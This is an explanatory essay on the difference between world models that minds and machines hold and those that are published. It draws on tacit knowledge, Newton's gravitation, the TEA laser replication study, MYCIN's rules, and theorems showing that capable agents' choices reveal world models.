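# Explicit and Implicit World Models in Minds and Machines: What Is Held, What Is Published and How Each Can Be Inspected

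## What it means to hold a model of the world and to publish one

A world model is a representation of the states that some part of the world can be in and of how one state leads to the next. A driver who brakes before the car ahead has slowed seems to use something like this, usually without ever having written it down. Scientists write their models down as equations, rules or computer code so that other people can read and test them. Artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, now forecast the weather, play board games and write prose using knowledge that no programmer typed in. People still disagree about whether a given network has a world model and how an outsider could find out, and some of the confusion comes from treating having a model as the same thing as stating one.

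A *held model* is a world model that a person or network has learned and can use, whether or not anyone has stated it. A *published model* is one that someone has stated in a public language (equations, rules or code), so that others can read and test it. It need not appear in a journal; the rules inside the lid of a board game are a published model of that game. Neither term implies that the model is correct.

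### A walker on five squares

A *state* is a set of facts about a situation that is enough to predict what can follow from it. For a ball in flight, the state must include velocity as well as position, because a ball at head height may be going up or coming down. The *transition function* is the rule or table that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and an action. States and a transition function make up a world model.

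A very small example has both. A walker stands on a row of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, and starts at square 1. The possible moves are left, stay and right. Left is illegal at square 1 and right is illegal at square 5. The published model fits on one line:

start at s = 1; s′ = s + a, where a is −1 (left), 0 (stay) or +1 (right); a move is legal only if 1 ≤ s′ ≤ 5.

Here s is the present square and s′ is the next one. Each legal move leads to its next square with probability 1. The move "right" takes the walker to square 2. The moves "right, right, left" take it to 2, then to 3, then back to 2. Both histories end in the same state, so the same moves and squares can follow either one. Predicting what can follow therefore requires knowing only the current square, not how the walker got there.

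A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and afterwards the weights usually stay fixed. The numbers the network computes internally while processing an input are called *activations*, and these change from input to input.

Suppose a network learns only from legal move sequences, such as "right, stay, right, left", and has to predict which moves can come next. It never receives a square number or a picture of the row. To match the published line on sequences of any length, it would need activations that distinguish the five squares, and weights that update those activations after each move and rule out illegal moves.

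The network needs at least five distinct conditions, one for each square, because if it merges any two squares it will get some continuation wrong. Squares 2, 3 and 4 all permit the same three moves, so a network could merge them and still be right about the next step. It would go wrong on the step after that, because "left, left" is possible from 3 and 4 but not from 2, and "right, right" is possible from 2 and 3 but not from 4.

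A respectable score is weak evidence that a network holds a model, because there are simpler ways to get one. The network could memorise sequences, but the number of legal sequences grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each further move, from 35 for four moves to 14,411 for ten. It could also ignore position and always list all three moves as possible. If the walker picks at random, with equal chances, among the moves open to it, then in the long run it spends 4 steps in 13 on an end square, where only two moves are open. The network's list would therefore be exactly right 9 times in 13.

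A network that held the model would still not hold it in the published notation. It might represent the five states as five patterns spread across hundreds of activations, or it might keep a running count of rights minus lefts, which goes from 0 to 4 and is the same model with other labels. The training data also doesn't show that the states are squares. A lift in a five-storey building, starting at the ground floor, produces the same sequences with "up" in place of "right" and "down" in place of "left". The network could learn at most which state leads to which.

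### Craik's model in the head and Polanyi's tacit knowledge

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) based a theory of thought on this kind of likeness. He defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a "relation-structure" similar to that of the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects under consideration. A model need not look like the original. Kelvin's tide predictor, his example, is a machine of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of various frequencies into one that closely follows the height of the tide at a given place.

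To predict with such a device, the user translates the outside process into symbols or machine positions, lets the machine (or a chain of reasoning) produce further symbols, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. Craik proposed that the nervous system works the same way, with patterns of nerve activity as the symbols. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to a situation before it arises, much as shipbuilders test a small hull in a tank before they build the liner.

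Craik offered this as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence for it scanty. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later rejected internal models for most intelligent behaviour. Two of Craik's warnings still hold. Any working model is in a sense an analogy, so it must break down somewhere. A symbol that stands for two distinct types of thing is liable to mislead, as happens in a network that has one condition for squares 2 and 3.

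On this account, the owner of a model need not be able to describe it. Michael Polanyi (1962), a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that he knew how to ride a bicycle and swim but could not say how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. In 1966 he wrote that we can know more than we can tell, and gave the example that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually cannot say how. He called knowledge that a person cannot fully put into words *tacit knowledge*, and he thought scientists relied on it too. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) held that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry, and that there are no firm rules for verifying or refuting the answer. If he was right, the people who produce published models rely on a good deal of knowledge they hold but cannot fully put into words.

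The bicycle example needs care because someone else may be able to explain how to balance even if the rider cannot. Karl von Drais, who invented the bicycle's forerunner, stated the basic strategy, which is to steer towards the side on which one is falling. Balancing may also involve little of a world model, since a well-tuned reflex could steer into a fall without representing what comes next. Kiesling's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* reports that the sociologist Harry Collins thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is, and divides it into three kinds. Roughly, somatic knowledge lies in the body, relational knowledge is what people could tell one another but do not, and collective knowledge belongs to a society more than to any one member. People can therefore be unable to tell what they know for several reasons, some of which can be overcome with effort.

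### Explicit to which reader

Whether a person can put knowledge into words is a poor test of whether it is explicit, though psychologists commonly use it. Someone who hears a noise behind a hedge can point straight at it and may have no better way to express where it is. Even a grammatical sentence can take a reader several minutes to understand.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh, in *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), started from arithmetic. The expression "the cube root of 125" specifies the number 5 but does not display it, so a reader has to compute it. Kirsh viewed computation as the process of making implicit information explicit, and he suggested measuring explicitness by how much computation a given user must do to extract the information. Whether the expression makes the number explicit therefore depends on the reader, since someone who knows the cubes by heart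 can recognize it as 5 without working it out.

The same is true of the walker's one-line model. The rule is explicit to a reader who knows algebra. It is less explicit that the walker can't be on square 5 after three moves, because the reader has to work out that three moves to the right reach only square 4. A child who has never seen an equation couldn't understand even the rule, and would find a drawing of five squares easier to follow.

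Kirsh's formal criterion counts information as explicit only if it can be extracted in a constant amount of processing time, a strict test that hardly any sentence of ordinary language would pass. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) proposes a compromise between judging a representation by its structure and judging it by the processing it demands, and treats explicitness as a continuous dimension. This seems better, because a weather map is more explicit to a sailor than a column of pressure readings, but no sharp line separates the two.

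Another theory, which the psychologists Dienes and Perner published in 1999, locates the difference inside the representation. *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction* restates the theory using the example of a device that recognises animals. The device enters a "cat" state when a cat is in front of its sensors and a "dog" state when a dog is. The difference between cat and dog is explicit because two different states of the device correspond to it. The "cat" state conveys that *this* is a cat, but no feature of the device corresponds to "this" as opposed to "that", so the device represents that part of the content only implicitly. In the same way, the angle of a honeybee's dance varies with the direction of the nectar, but nothing in the dance corresponds to the fact that it is about nectar. Similarly, nothing in a network that learned only the walker's moves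 determines whether they concern squares or the floors of a building.

They apply the same test to human knowledge and get a series of levels. At the lowest level, a person represents only a property. People with blindsight, who have lost sight in part of the visual field through brain damage, can reliably say whether a shape there is a square or a circle, but give no sign of representing the fact that a square is in front of them. At a higher level, a person represents the whole proposition, including when it holds and whether it is a fact. At the highest level, the person also represents that they know it, for instance because they see it, and only then can they report it with confidence. Someone may therefore use knowledge to make a choice while sincerely denying that they have it.

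Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999) objected that the theory makes implicit knowledge inert. If every observable effect is attributed to a representation that is at least minimally explicit, then only explicit knowledge ever causes anything. Dienes and Perner denied that this follows. The objection seems to have some force against their definition, because in blindsight the correct answer is produced by the state for "square", which counts as explicit on their test. It has no force against a definition that refers to a reader, because activations that track the walker's square could be unreadable to everyone and still determine each prediction the network makes.

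The two approaches can therefore classify the same network in opposite ways. By Dienes and Perner's test, a network with five separate internal conditions represents the square explicitly. By Kirsh's, the square may be explicit to the network's own later stages, which can use it after a little arithmetic, but deeply implicit to a researcher looking at a list of a thousand numbers. The reader matters most when inspecting a system, so knowledge is *explicit* to a given reader when it is in a form that reader can read directly, and *implicit* when a system stores it and can use it but has not stated it in such a form.

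### Four combinations of holding and publishing

A system can hold a model without publishing it and publish one without holding it, which leaves four combinations, all of them common.

*Held and published.* A draughts player foresees the replies to a move and can also write out the rules for a beginner.

A person can hold a model of the world without publishing it. A woman who has lived in an old town all her life walks to any shop by the shortest way, and finds the next-shortest when a street is closed, yet she cannot draw a map or give a visitor directions. Her detours suggest that she has a model of the town, because a memorised route would fail at the first closed street.

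A model can be published but not held. A student recites that force equals mass times acceleration, and a minute later explains that a ball still rising after it has left the hand must have a force pushing it upwards. The student can state the textbook law but does not use it to make predictions.

Sometimes nobody holds or has published a model of how something works. Suppose the fuse box in an old house has no labels and the previous owner is dead. Each switch cuts off a particular room, but nobody knows which one or has a record of it. The new owner will have to flip switches and see which lights go out.

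These distinctions are not sharp. The student may apply the law correctly to familiar types of exam problem and abandon it everywhere else, and so hold it only for a narrow range of situations. A published model of the town also may not match the one the resident holds. The town council has presumably published a street map, but she may know a passage through a courtyard that the map omits, and she may be wrong about a street that the map shows correctly.

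A person can hold one model of the world and state another. In a Physics Today article on the stability of the bicycle, the chemist David Jones described his attempt to build a bicycle that nobody could ride. According to simple theories, the spinning front wheel helps stabilise a bicycle because a spinning wheel resists being tilted. Jones mounted a second wheel on the front fork, clear of the ground, so that he could spin it the opposite way and cancel the effect. The theory implied that even an experienced rider would be baffled. Jones, who thought his riding skill average, rode the bicycle easily with the extra wheel spinning in either direction or not at all. His expectations about bicycles came from a theory he could state and a skill he could only use, and the two disagreed. Checking the theory's algebra would not have revealed what his skill relied on, and riding the bicycle did not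 give him a better theory.

The same can be true of a neural network that produces language. Asked about the walker, it might print the correct rule for five squares while its predictions of the next move allow a sixth, or print a wrong rule while predicting every move correctly. A reader can check the printed rule against the row of squares, but a researcher checking the held model has to test the network's predictions on new sequences or look for the five squares among its activations. Researchers have since used these methods on networks trained on planetary orbits and games of Othello.

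## Reading a published scientific model

Newton's law of gravitation is only a little longer than the walker's rule. In modern notation it is

F = GMm/r².

F is the force with which two bodies attract each other, M and m are their masses, and r is the distance between their centres. G is a constant, the same for every pair of bodies. A second law, force equals mass times acceleration, gives the change in velocity that the force produces. The two laws together make a world model. Its state is the mass, position and velocity of every body, and the laws determine the positions and velocities a moment later from that state.

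### What a reader can do with Newton's law

Suppose a planet goes round the Sun in a circle of radius r at a steady speed v. Moving in a circle takes an acceleration of v²/r towards the centre, and gravity supplies it, so

GMm/r² = mv²/r.

The planet's mass m cancels, which leaves v² = GM/r. In one period T the planet travels the whole circumference, so v = 2πr/T. Putting this into the previous equation and rearranging gives

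T² = 4π²r³/(GM).

Earth and Mars orbit the same Sun, so dividing the equation for Mars by the equation for Earth removes everything except distances and periods. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so the square of its year, measured in Earth years, is 1.524³, or about 3.54. Its year is therefore about 1.88 Earth years, or 687 days, which matches what astronomers observe. Real orbits are ellipses, but the formula still holds if r is half the ellipse's long axis, which is what 1.524 measures.

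A reader can check the algebra by working out the units. G is in cubic metres per kilogram per second squared, so r³/(GM) is in seconds squared and T is in seconds, as it should be. A reader who had written r² by mistake would get seconds squared per metre and know that something was wrong. The check wouldn't catch 2π² in place of 4π², because numerical factors have no units.

A reader can also apply the formula to cases nobody has seen. If the Sun had four times its mass, a planet at the same distance would have a year half as long. With the Earth's mass in place of the Sun's, the formula gives an orbital period of about 92 minutes for a satellite 400 kilometres above the ground, which could have been calculated long before there were satellites. The reader can also change the law. If gravity fell off with the cube of the distance instead of the square, Mars's year would be 2.32 Earth years,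 which is longer than its actual year and so counts against that version.

The assumptions can all be found too, though this takes more care. The derivation treats the Sun as fixed and leaves out the other planets. Letting the Sun move only requires replacing M with M + m. For Jupiter, which has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, this shortens the calculated year of nearly twelve Earth years by about two days. The law itself doesn't include time, so it assumes that gravity acts instantly over any distance. Cancelling m also assumes that the mass that resists a push is the same quantity as the mass that gravity pulls on.

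Johannes Kepler had already published the relation between T² and r³ in 1619, based on the observed motions of the planets. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes equations that summarise a regularity from equations that explain it by a mechanism, and calls Newton's laws deeper and more general than Kepler's. Both models give the same length for Mars's year, but Kepler's relation doesn't include mass, so it can't be used to predict how a heavier Sun would change that length. King concludes that an equation's depth can't generally be reduced to how well it predicts data held back for testing. Similarly, if a network trained on orbits predicts positions accurately, that alone doesn't show which kind of model it has learned.

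### Mercury and the search for the error

Under Newton's law, a single planet orbiting a perfectly round Sun would retrace the same ellipse forever. The pull of other planets slowly rotates the ellipse, by an amount astronomers could calculate. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's ellipse was rotating faster than it should. Later, better measurements put the excess at 43 arcseconds a century. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, so the excess alone would take about three million years to rotate the ellipse once. Newton had been dead for more than a century, but astronomers could test his law without asking him what he had meant.

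Anyone who could do the calculation could see that the model disagreed with observations of Mercury, but it was much harder to tell which part of the model was wrong. As King points out, a failed prediction rarely refutes a theory outright, because the fault may lie in another assumption or in the instruments. Le Verrier suspected that the model's list of bodies was incomplete. He had already explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune, so he proposed another inside Mercury's orbit, but astronomers searched for it and found nothing. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed changing the exponent in r² from 2 to 2.00000016. This produces Mercury's extra precession, but it should also rotate the Moon's orbit by more than 100 extra arcseconds a century, which later work on the Moon's motion ruled out. In 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravitation gave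 Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds a century without adjusting any number to fit.

So it took 56 years to find the error, even though everyone could read the model. But people could change each suspected part without changing the rest, and others could check the consequences elsewhere.

### The laser that nobody could build from the paper

Astronomers could test Newton's law by observing planets that already existed. Many scientific papers describe something that readers have to make before they can test it, and reading the paper is often not enough to make it.

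In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. No one else had got beyond about half that pressure. The next year the sociologist Harry Collins tracked down seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, including unpublished internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories learned from others that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff.

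The laboratory that developed one design of the laser supplied equations for the curved shape of its electrodes, and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to machine. Another British laboratory filed them roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The equations were explicit, but the builders did not know how far they could safely depart from them. A reader can calculate how a tiny change in the exponent of Newton's law of gravitation would affect Mercury's orbit, but nobody had a good enough theory of the laser to do the same for the electrodes. One of the laser's developers told Collins that he had four theories of how these devices worked, and that they contradicted each other.

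Some of the information missing from the papers was withheld rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that an article gave enough to prove priority but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In other cases, the experts themselves didn't know what mattered. One laser turned out to depend on the inductance of its transformer, which people had thought insignificant, and a visitor from the Canadian laboratory noticed this only because of his previous experience. The best evidence that some knowledge couldn't be conveyed in words is that two attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars, but had never built the laser, both failed, though two cases are not many. Collins also warned that the field was untypical because it was new and experimental, and that someone might yet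 reinvent the laser without reading anything.

A later article gave much more detail than the early ones, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it, and began by telephoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. Collins didn't yet know whether the attempt would succeed. The article suggests that much of the missing knowledge could be written down with enough effort, though ordinary methods sections still rely a good deal on what the reader already knows. King's examples are "overnight" and "washed thoroughly", which are precise only to people who know how laboratories in the field work.

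### Rules without their reasons

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, had these problems even though its medical knowledge consisted of rules that anyone could print out in English. When a user asked "why?", it displayed the rule it was using. William Clancey, who worked on the project, tried to turn the rules into a course for medical students and found that they explained surprisingly little. An edited version of his 1983 article is available as a book chapter.

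Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* examines at length a rule that forbids tetracycline for patients under 8 years old. The drug settles in growing bones and teeth and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program contains none of this explanation. A doctor who knows the reason can weigh stained teeth against a dangerous infection that no other drug will cure, while a reader who has only the rule can't tell when to break it or why the limit is 8. Ten years later, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) gave the age as 7, and a reader can't tell from the rule whether the difference matters.

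Other knowledge was implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. Some rules first checked that the patient was over 17 and then whether the patient was an alcoholic. This order spared doctors from being asked whether a small child was an alcoholic, but a reader had to guess that purpose. The order of the rules themselves often had no medical purpose. MYCIN tried them in numerical order, so the sequence of its questions depended partly on when somebody had typed each rule in.

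When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't. No one had hidden the intermediate steps of the reasoning. An expert doesn't need to go through them because they stay the same from one patient to the next. Wallis and Shortliffe also observed that rules written for efficiency tend to omit mechanisms that experts know and a novice may need.

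Clancey put some of the reasons back. He wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of bacterium, the program's explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and leaves the patient less able to resist them. So at least some of what the rules omitted could be written down. But such explanations have no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule leads to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, and each step of that chemistry has reasons of its own.

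Newton's law also leaves the cause of gravity unexplained. Newton declined to guess at it publicly, and his readers could calculate orbits without it. Readers can still understand a model when a reason is missing, but the gap limits which questions they can answer with it. MYCIN's rules left out far too much of the reasoning behind them to be suitable for teaching.

### When nobody can follow the whole calculation

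A model can include every rule it needs and still require more calculation than a reader can follow. The formula for a circular orbit deals with two bodies. To model all the planets at once, astronomers have a computer apply Newton's law repeatedly, in small time steps. The Sun and eight planets make 36 pairs of bodies, so simulating a century in one-day steps takes about 1.3 million force calculations. Anyone could check one of these by hand, but checking them all at one a minute, without sleep, would take two and a half years.

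The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argued that computer simulations are a distinctively new set of methods that raise new issues for the philosophy of science, including what he called epistemic opacity. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, quote his definition, by which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that is relevant to knowing the result. A program can therefore be opaque to everyone who uses it even if they can inspect every line. For example, many specialists write different parts of a weather simulation, and probably none of them could follow the whole.

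The word "all" makes this a strict standard. Teams of clerks once did long astronomical calculations, and by this definition their work must have been opaque to each of them. That gives some support to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who doubted that simulations raise any new philosophical problem. But a supervisor could at least hope to go through all the clerks' sheets, which nobody can hope to do with every step of a modern simulation.

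A reader can still test a program that is opaque in this way. An astronomer can run the planetary program with only the Sun and Mars and see whether Mars takes 687 days to complete an orbit, or halve the time step and see whether the answers change. Checks like these can be enough to justify believing a simulation's result, on an account that Durán developed with Nico Formanek and that Buijsman and Durán describe. It holds that a person is justified in believing the result if the simulation is reliable, and that evidence of reliability can come from testing, a record of successful use or expert knowledge. The account doesn't settle how to combine these kinds of evidence, or which cases a given record of success applies to.

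### Whether any model is fully explicit

One could go further and conclude that no model is ever fully explicit. Collins held that all knowledge, "however pure", consists partly of tacit rules that it may be impossible in principle to formulate. In his example, a pupil solving an algebraic equation has to know that x means the same in chalk as in ballpoint, and that it can stand for anything but must stand for the same thing throughout one problem. Writing these rules down doesn't help much, because the list becomes more confusing as it grows and the pupil would need to know how to apply each new rule. Clancey's endless chain of reasons supports a similar conclusion by a different argument.

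This seems right as a claim about everything a reader needs besides the text itself. But it applies to every text, so it can't explain why Le Verrier could use Newton's law without meeting Newton, while the laser builders had to telephone other scientists.

A published model is better judged by whether people who disagree can use it to agree on a test. Two astronomers may disagree with each other and with Newton about what gravity is, but both will calculate from his model that Mars takes 1.88 years to orbit the Sun, and both can check this by observation. The model doesn't have to include everything its author understood, any more than a contract has to include everything the parties were thinking. The astronomers still need tacit knowledge from training in algebra and in using telescopes, but they share enough of it that they rarely have to argue about it. Clancey took a related view in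 1993, writing that whether a design is a "glass box" that people can see into depends on its relation to the practices of a community.

The laser papers did badly by this standard, because a laser that failed to work might have meant either a wrong design or a badly made copy. MYCIN's rules did better because doctors could compare the program's advice with their own, case by case, though the tetracycline rule didn't help them with an exception.

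Agreed tests aren't quite enough either. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Anyone can read and check an entry, but a tester who finds 120 correct entries learns only about those 120, because nothing connects them to the unchecked ones. Newton's law, by contrast, covers Mars, Mercury and a satellite in one line, so a failure in any of these cases casts doubt on all of them.

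### Publishing a network's weights

Worden's table is meant to resemble a neural network. A company can publish a trained network by releasing its weights, which lets readers inspect every number. A reader can compute the output for any input, as with Newton's law, but can do little else. The weights generally have no units to check, and none of them is the mass of the Sun, so the reader can't double that mass to see what would happen to the planets. According to King, someone can state what a variable in a symbolic model means independently of any particular calculation, whereas a network's knowledge is spread over many numbers, and a single number may contribute to many concepts.

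The limits of a network are also hard to read from its weights. Buijsman and Durán discuss a network that researchers trained to replace part of a climate model. It failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 kelvin, because it couldn't handle temperatures above those in its training data. Newton's law of gravitation doesn't show that it will fail for Mercury's orbit either, but it does show its assumption that gravity acts instantly, which a critic could question before anyone observed a planet departing from the law's predictions.

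King adds that the divide between the two kinds of model is not absolute. Chemists can design a network so that the energy it predicts for a molecule stays the same when the molecule rotates. A reader of the design can prove this for every molecule and every possible setting of the weights, without running the network. One network with such symmetries built in also needed far fewer training examples than many earlier methods.

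Worden goes much further than King and claims that nobody could ever construct a manageable theory of a large network, because the theory would have to list all its weights. This doesn't follow, because the number of weights doesn't show whether a shorter description exists. A multiplication table for the numbers up to a thousand has a million entries, but if they are all correct, one line describes them all, and a short program could check every entry against that line. A network with billions of weights may also have a much shorter description that nobody has found.

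## Proofs that a capable agent must have a world model

Researchers can learn something about what a network knows without reading its weights, by studying the job it does. If a job can't be done well without a world model, then any system that does it well must have one. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that some jobs require a world model.

### The good regulator theorem and Brooks's reply

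The best-known attempt at a proof is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does a room's temperature. People often take the title to mean that controlling a system requires having a model of it.

According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the theorem itself proves only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed response as a model because it matches every state of the system to an action. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the theorem a still weaker reading, in which at least one of the best possible regulators responds this way.

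The fixed response could also be the same for every state, a weakness that Wentworth discussed in 2021. Suppose a canal stays level as long as its sluice gate is shut, whatever the river beside it does. The best gatekeeper always keeps the gate shut, which requires no information about the river. He still counts as a model of the river because every river height has a corresponding action, but nobody could learn anything about the river by watching him.

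In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can keep observing its surroundings doesn't need to predict them. He thought all intelligent behaviour could arise from such loops between perception and action. Richens and colleagues grant that later work has largely supported him, because "model-free" systems, which learn what to do without being built to predict the next state, now handle a wide range of tasks, but they add that some of these systems may have learned a model implicitly. The 1970 theorem can't settle whether intelligent behaviour requires a model, since a robot that did the same thing everywhere could satisfy it.

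### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues require much more of an agent than keeping a system steady. Their agent acts in a world with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The transition function never changes, the agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The agent's *policy* is the rule that picks its next action, given a goal and everything that has happened so far. The same goal and history always produce the same action.

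The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its *depth*, n, is the number of simple goals in the sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its *failure rate*. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

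Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate of P, written P̂, for every such transition, and that for n greater than 1

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

This holds however the agent works inside and however it learned.

### How an opening move reveals a probability

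The proof shows how to make the estimate, and the walker on five squares can illustrate the method. Suppose the floor is now slippery, so that moving right from square 2 reaches square 3 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the walker where it is, as an illegal move does. A tester wants to find this probability but can only give the agent goals and watch its first move.

The tester sets a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways. It can start with "left", and must then reach square 3 *at most* k times in its next ten attempts to move right from square 2. Or it can start with "right", and must then reach square 3 *more than* k times in ten attempts. There is no time limit and the agent can always get back to square 2, so neither option is harder to carry out, and the agent only has to decide which result is more likely.

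| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The tester raises k one step at a time and notes where the opening move switches from right to left. Here the best possible agent switches at k = 7, so the estimate is 7/10, or 0.7. The estimate usually isn't exact, but such an agent always switches at a k within one of the average number of successes, so more attempts give a finer estimate.

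An agent with δ above zero may choose the less likely result if the two chances are close enough. With δ = 0.1, the two chances aren't close enough anywhere in the table, so the agent must also switch at 7. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. The tester recovers the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every square, move and next square.

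### How accurate the recovered model is

Each attempt adds two links to the chain, one for making the move and one for its result, and the opening move adds one more, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50), or 0.10, so the estimate must lie between 0.40 and 0.60. With δ = 0.9, the agent may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success. The bound is then 0.32 at depth 51, but it falls back to 0.10 at depth 501. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it keeps up that level of success on long enough goals.

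For a rare event with P = 0.01, however, the bound is about 0.02 (with n = 51 and δ = 0 as before), which is twice the probability itself. The event has a 78% chance of never happening in 25 attempts, so "at most k" is always the better option, and even a perfect agent would make the same choices as if the event were impossible. The choices would first differ at 69 attempts, a depth of 139. An agent that is competent only at shorter goals may never have learned that the event can happen, even if it would be a disaster.

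The bound is zero when P is 0 or 1, so on the original floor, where no move slips, the agent's choices would reveal the walker's transition function exactly.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. The mean error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171, for the least-trained agents and goals of depth up to 10, to 0.031, for the most-trained agents and much deeper goals. For the least-trained agents, goals of depth 600 reduced the error only to 0.155. These agents had presumably learned too little about the world for deeper goals to help much, since 500 steps allow only about five trials of each action in each state.

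All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked well for agents whose average failure rate on deep goals was low, which suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary. But the experiment doesn't count against Brooks, because the agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The procedure recovered these models from behaviour alone, but no one has yet shown that it would work on an agent built without a model.

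### Goals that end after one move

A second theorem in the same paper covers agents that pursue only immediate goals, those they must achieve with their first action. If a walker on square 2 has to be on square 3 next, the best agent moves right whether that works 70% of the time or 10%, because no other move can get there. We can therefore infer from the agent's choice which move is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed.

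Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices give no information about the size of any single transition probability, even if the agent is perfect at every immediate goal. They consider a world where all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then equally good, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any probabilities.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this with the weakness of the good regulator theorem. A constant response like the gatekeeper's can be enough for immediate control, but it fails once goals require several coordinated steps. The result is compatible with agents that don't need a model, such as the reactive robots Brooks had in mind or a cyclist who balances by reflex, although they may have one anyway.

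### When the world changes

A year earlier, Richens and Everitt had studied an agent that must cope with changes in the world while its goal stays the same. The agent's decision doesn't affect the facts it is judging, as when a doctor sorts patients by risk. These facts are variables that influence one another, and a *causal model* specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. It predicts what happens when someone forces a variable to a new value, which a table of correlations does not.

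Suppose the doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To judge risks well there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that if an agent decides nearly as well as possible after every change in a certain broad class, and knows which change has occurred, then its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the outcome. The proof again works by finding the points at which the agent's decision switches, here as the tester varies the mixture of changes. The theorem doesn't cover some finely tuned worlds, and the decisions of a less than optimal agent may not reveal weak causal links.

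They also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for good decisions after such changes. The main limitation is that the result covers only decisions that don't affect the world, so it doesn't apply to the walker. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the world.

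An agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed world than with a new goal. If each state records whether a patient has an infection and whether the patient has a fever, a transition function can give the probability of every combination tomorrow without showing which causes which. An agent could plan perfectly with that function. But if everyone on a ward has taken a drug that lowers fever, a doctor deciding who is infected needs to know that infection causes fever and not the reverse.

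Nayebi shows that neither kind of competence generally reveals what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. For example, if two treatments each cure half of all patients, they might cure the same half or opposite halves, and the transition function would be identical in either case.

### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removed both assumptions.

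An agent that chooses its opening move by tossing a fair coin reveals nothing about the probabilities, yet it can still achieve at least half of the best possible success rate. Cifuentes's proof therefore requires δ to be below 0.5, and its bound is looser. For P = 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.18 instead of 0.10. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. With ten attempts, the original either-or goal covers 1,024 sequences of successes and failures, whereas his alternatives need only two, such as three successes in a row or five failures in a row.

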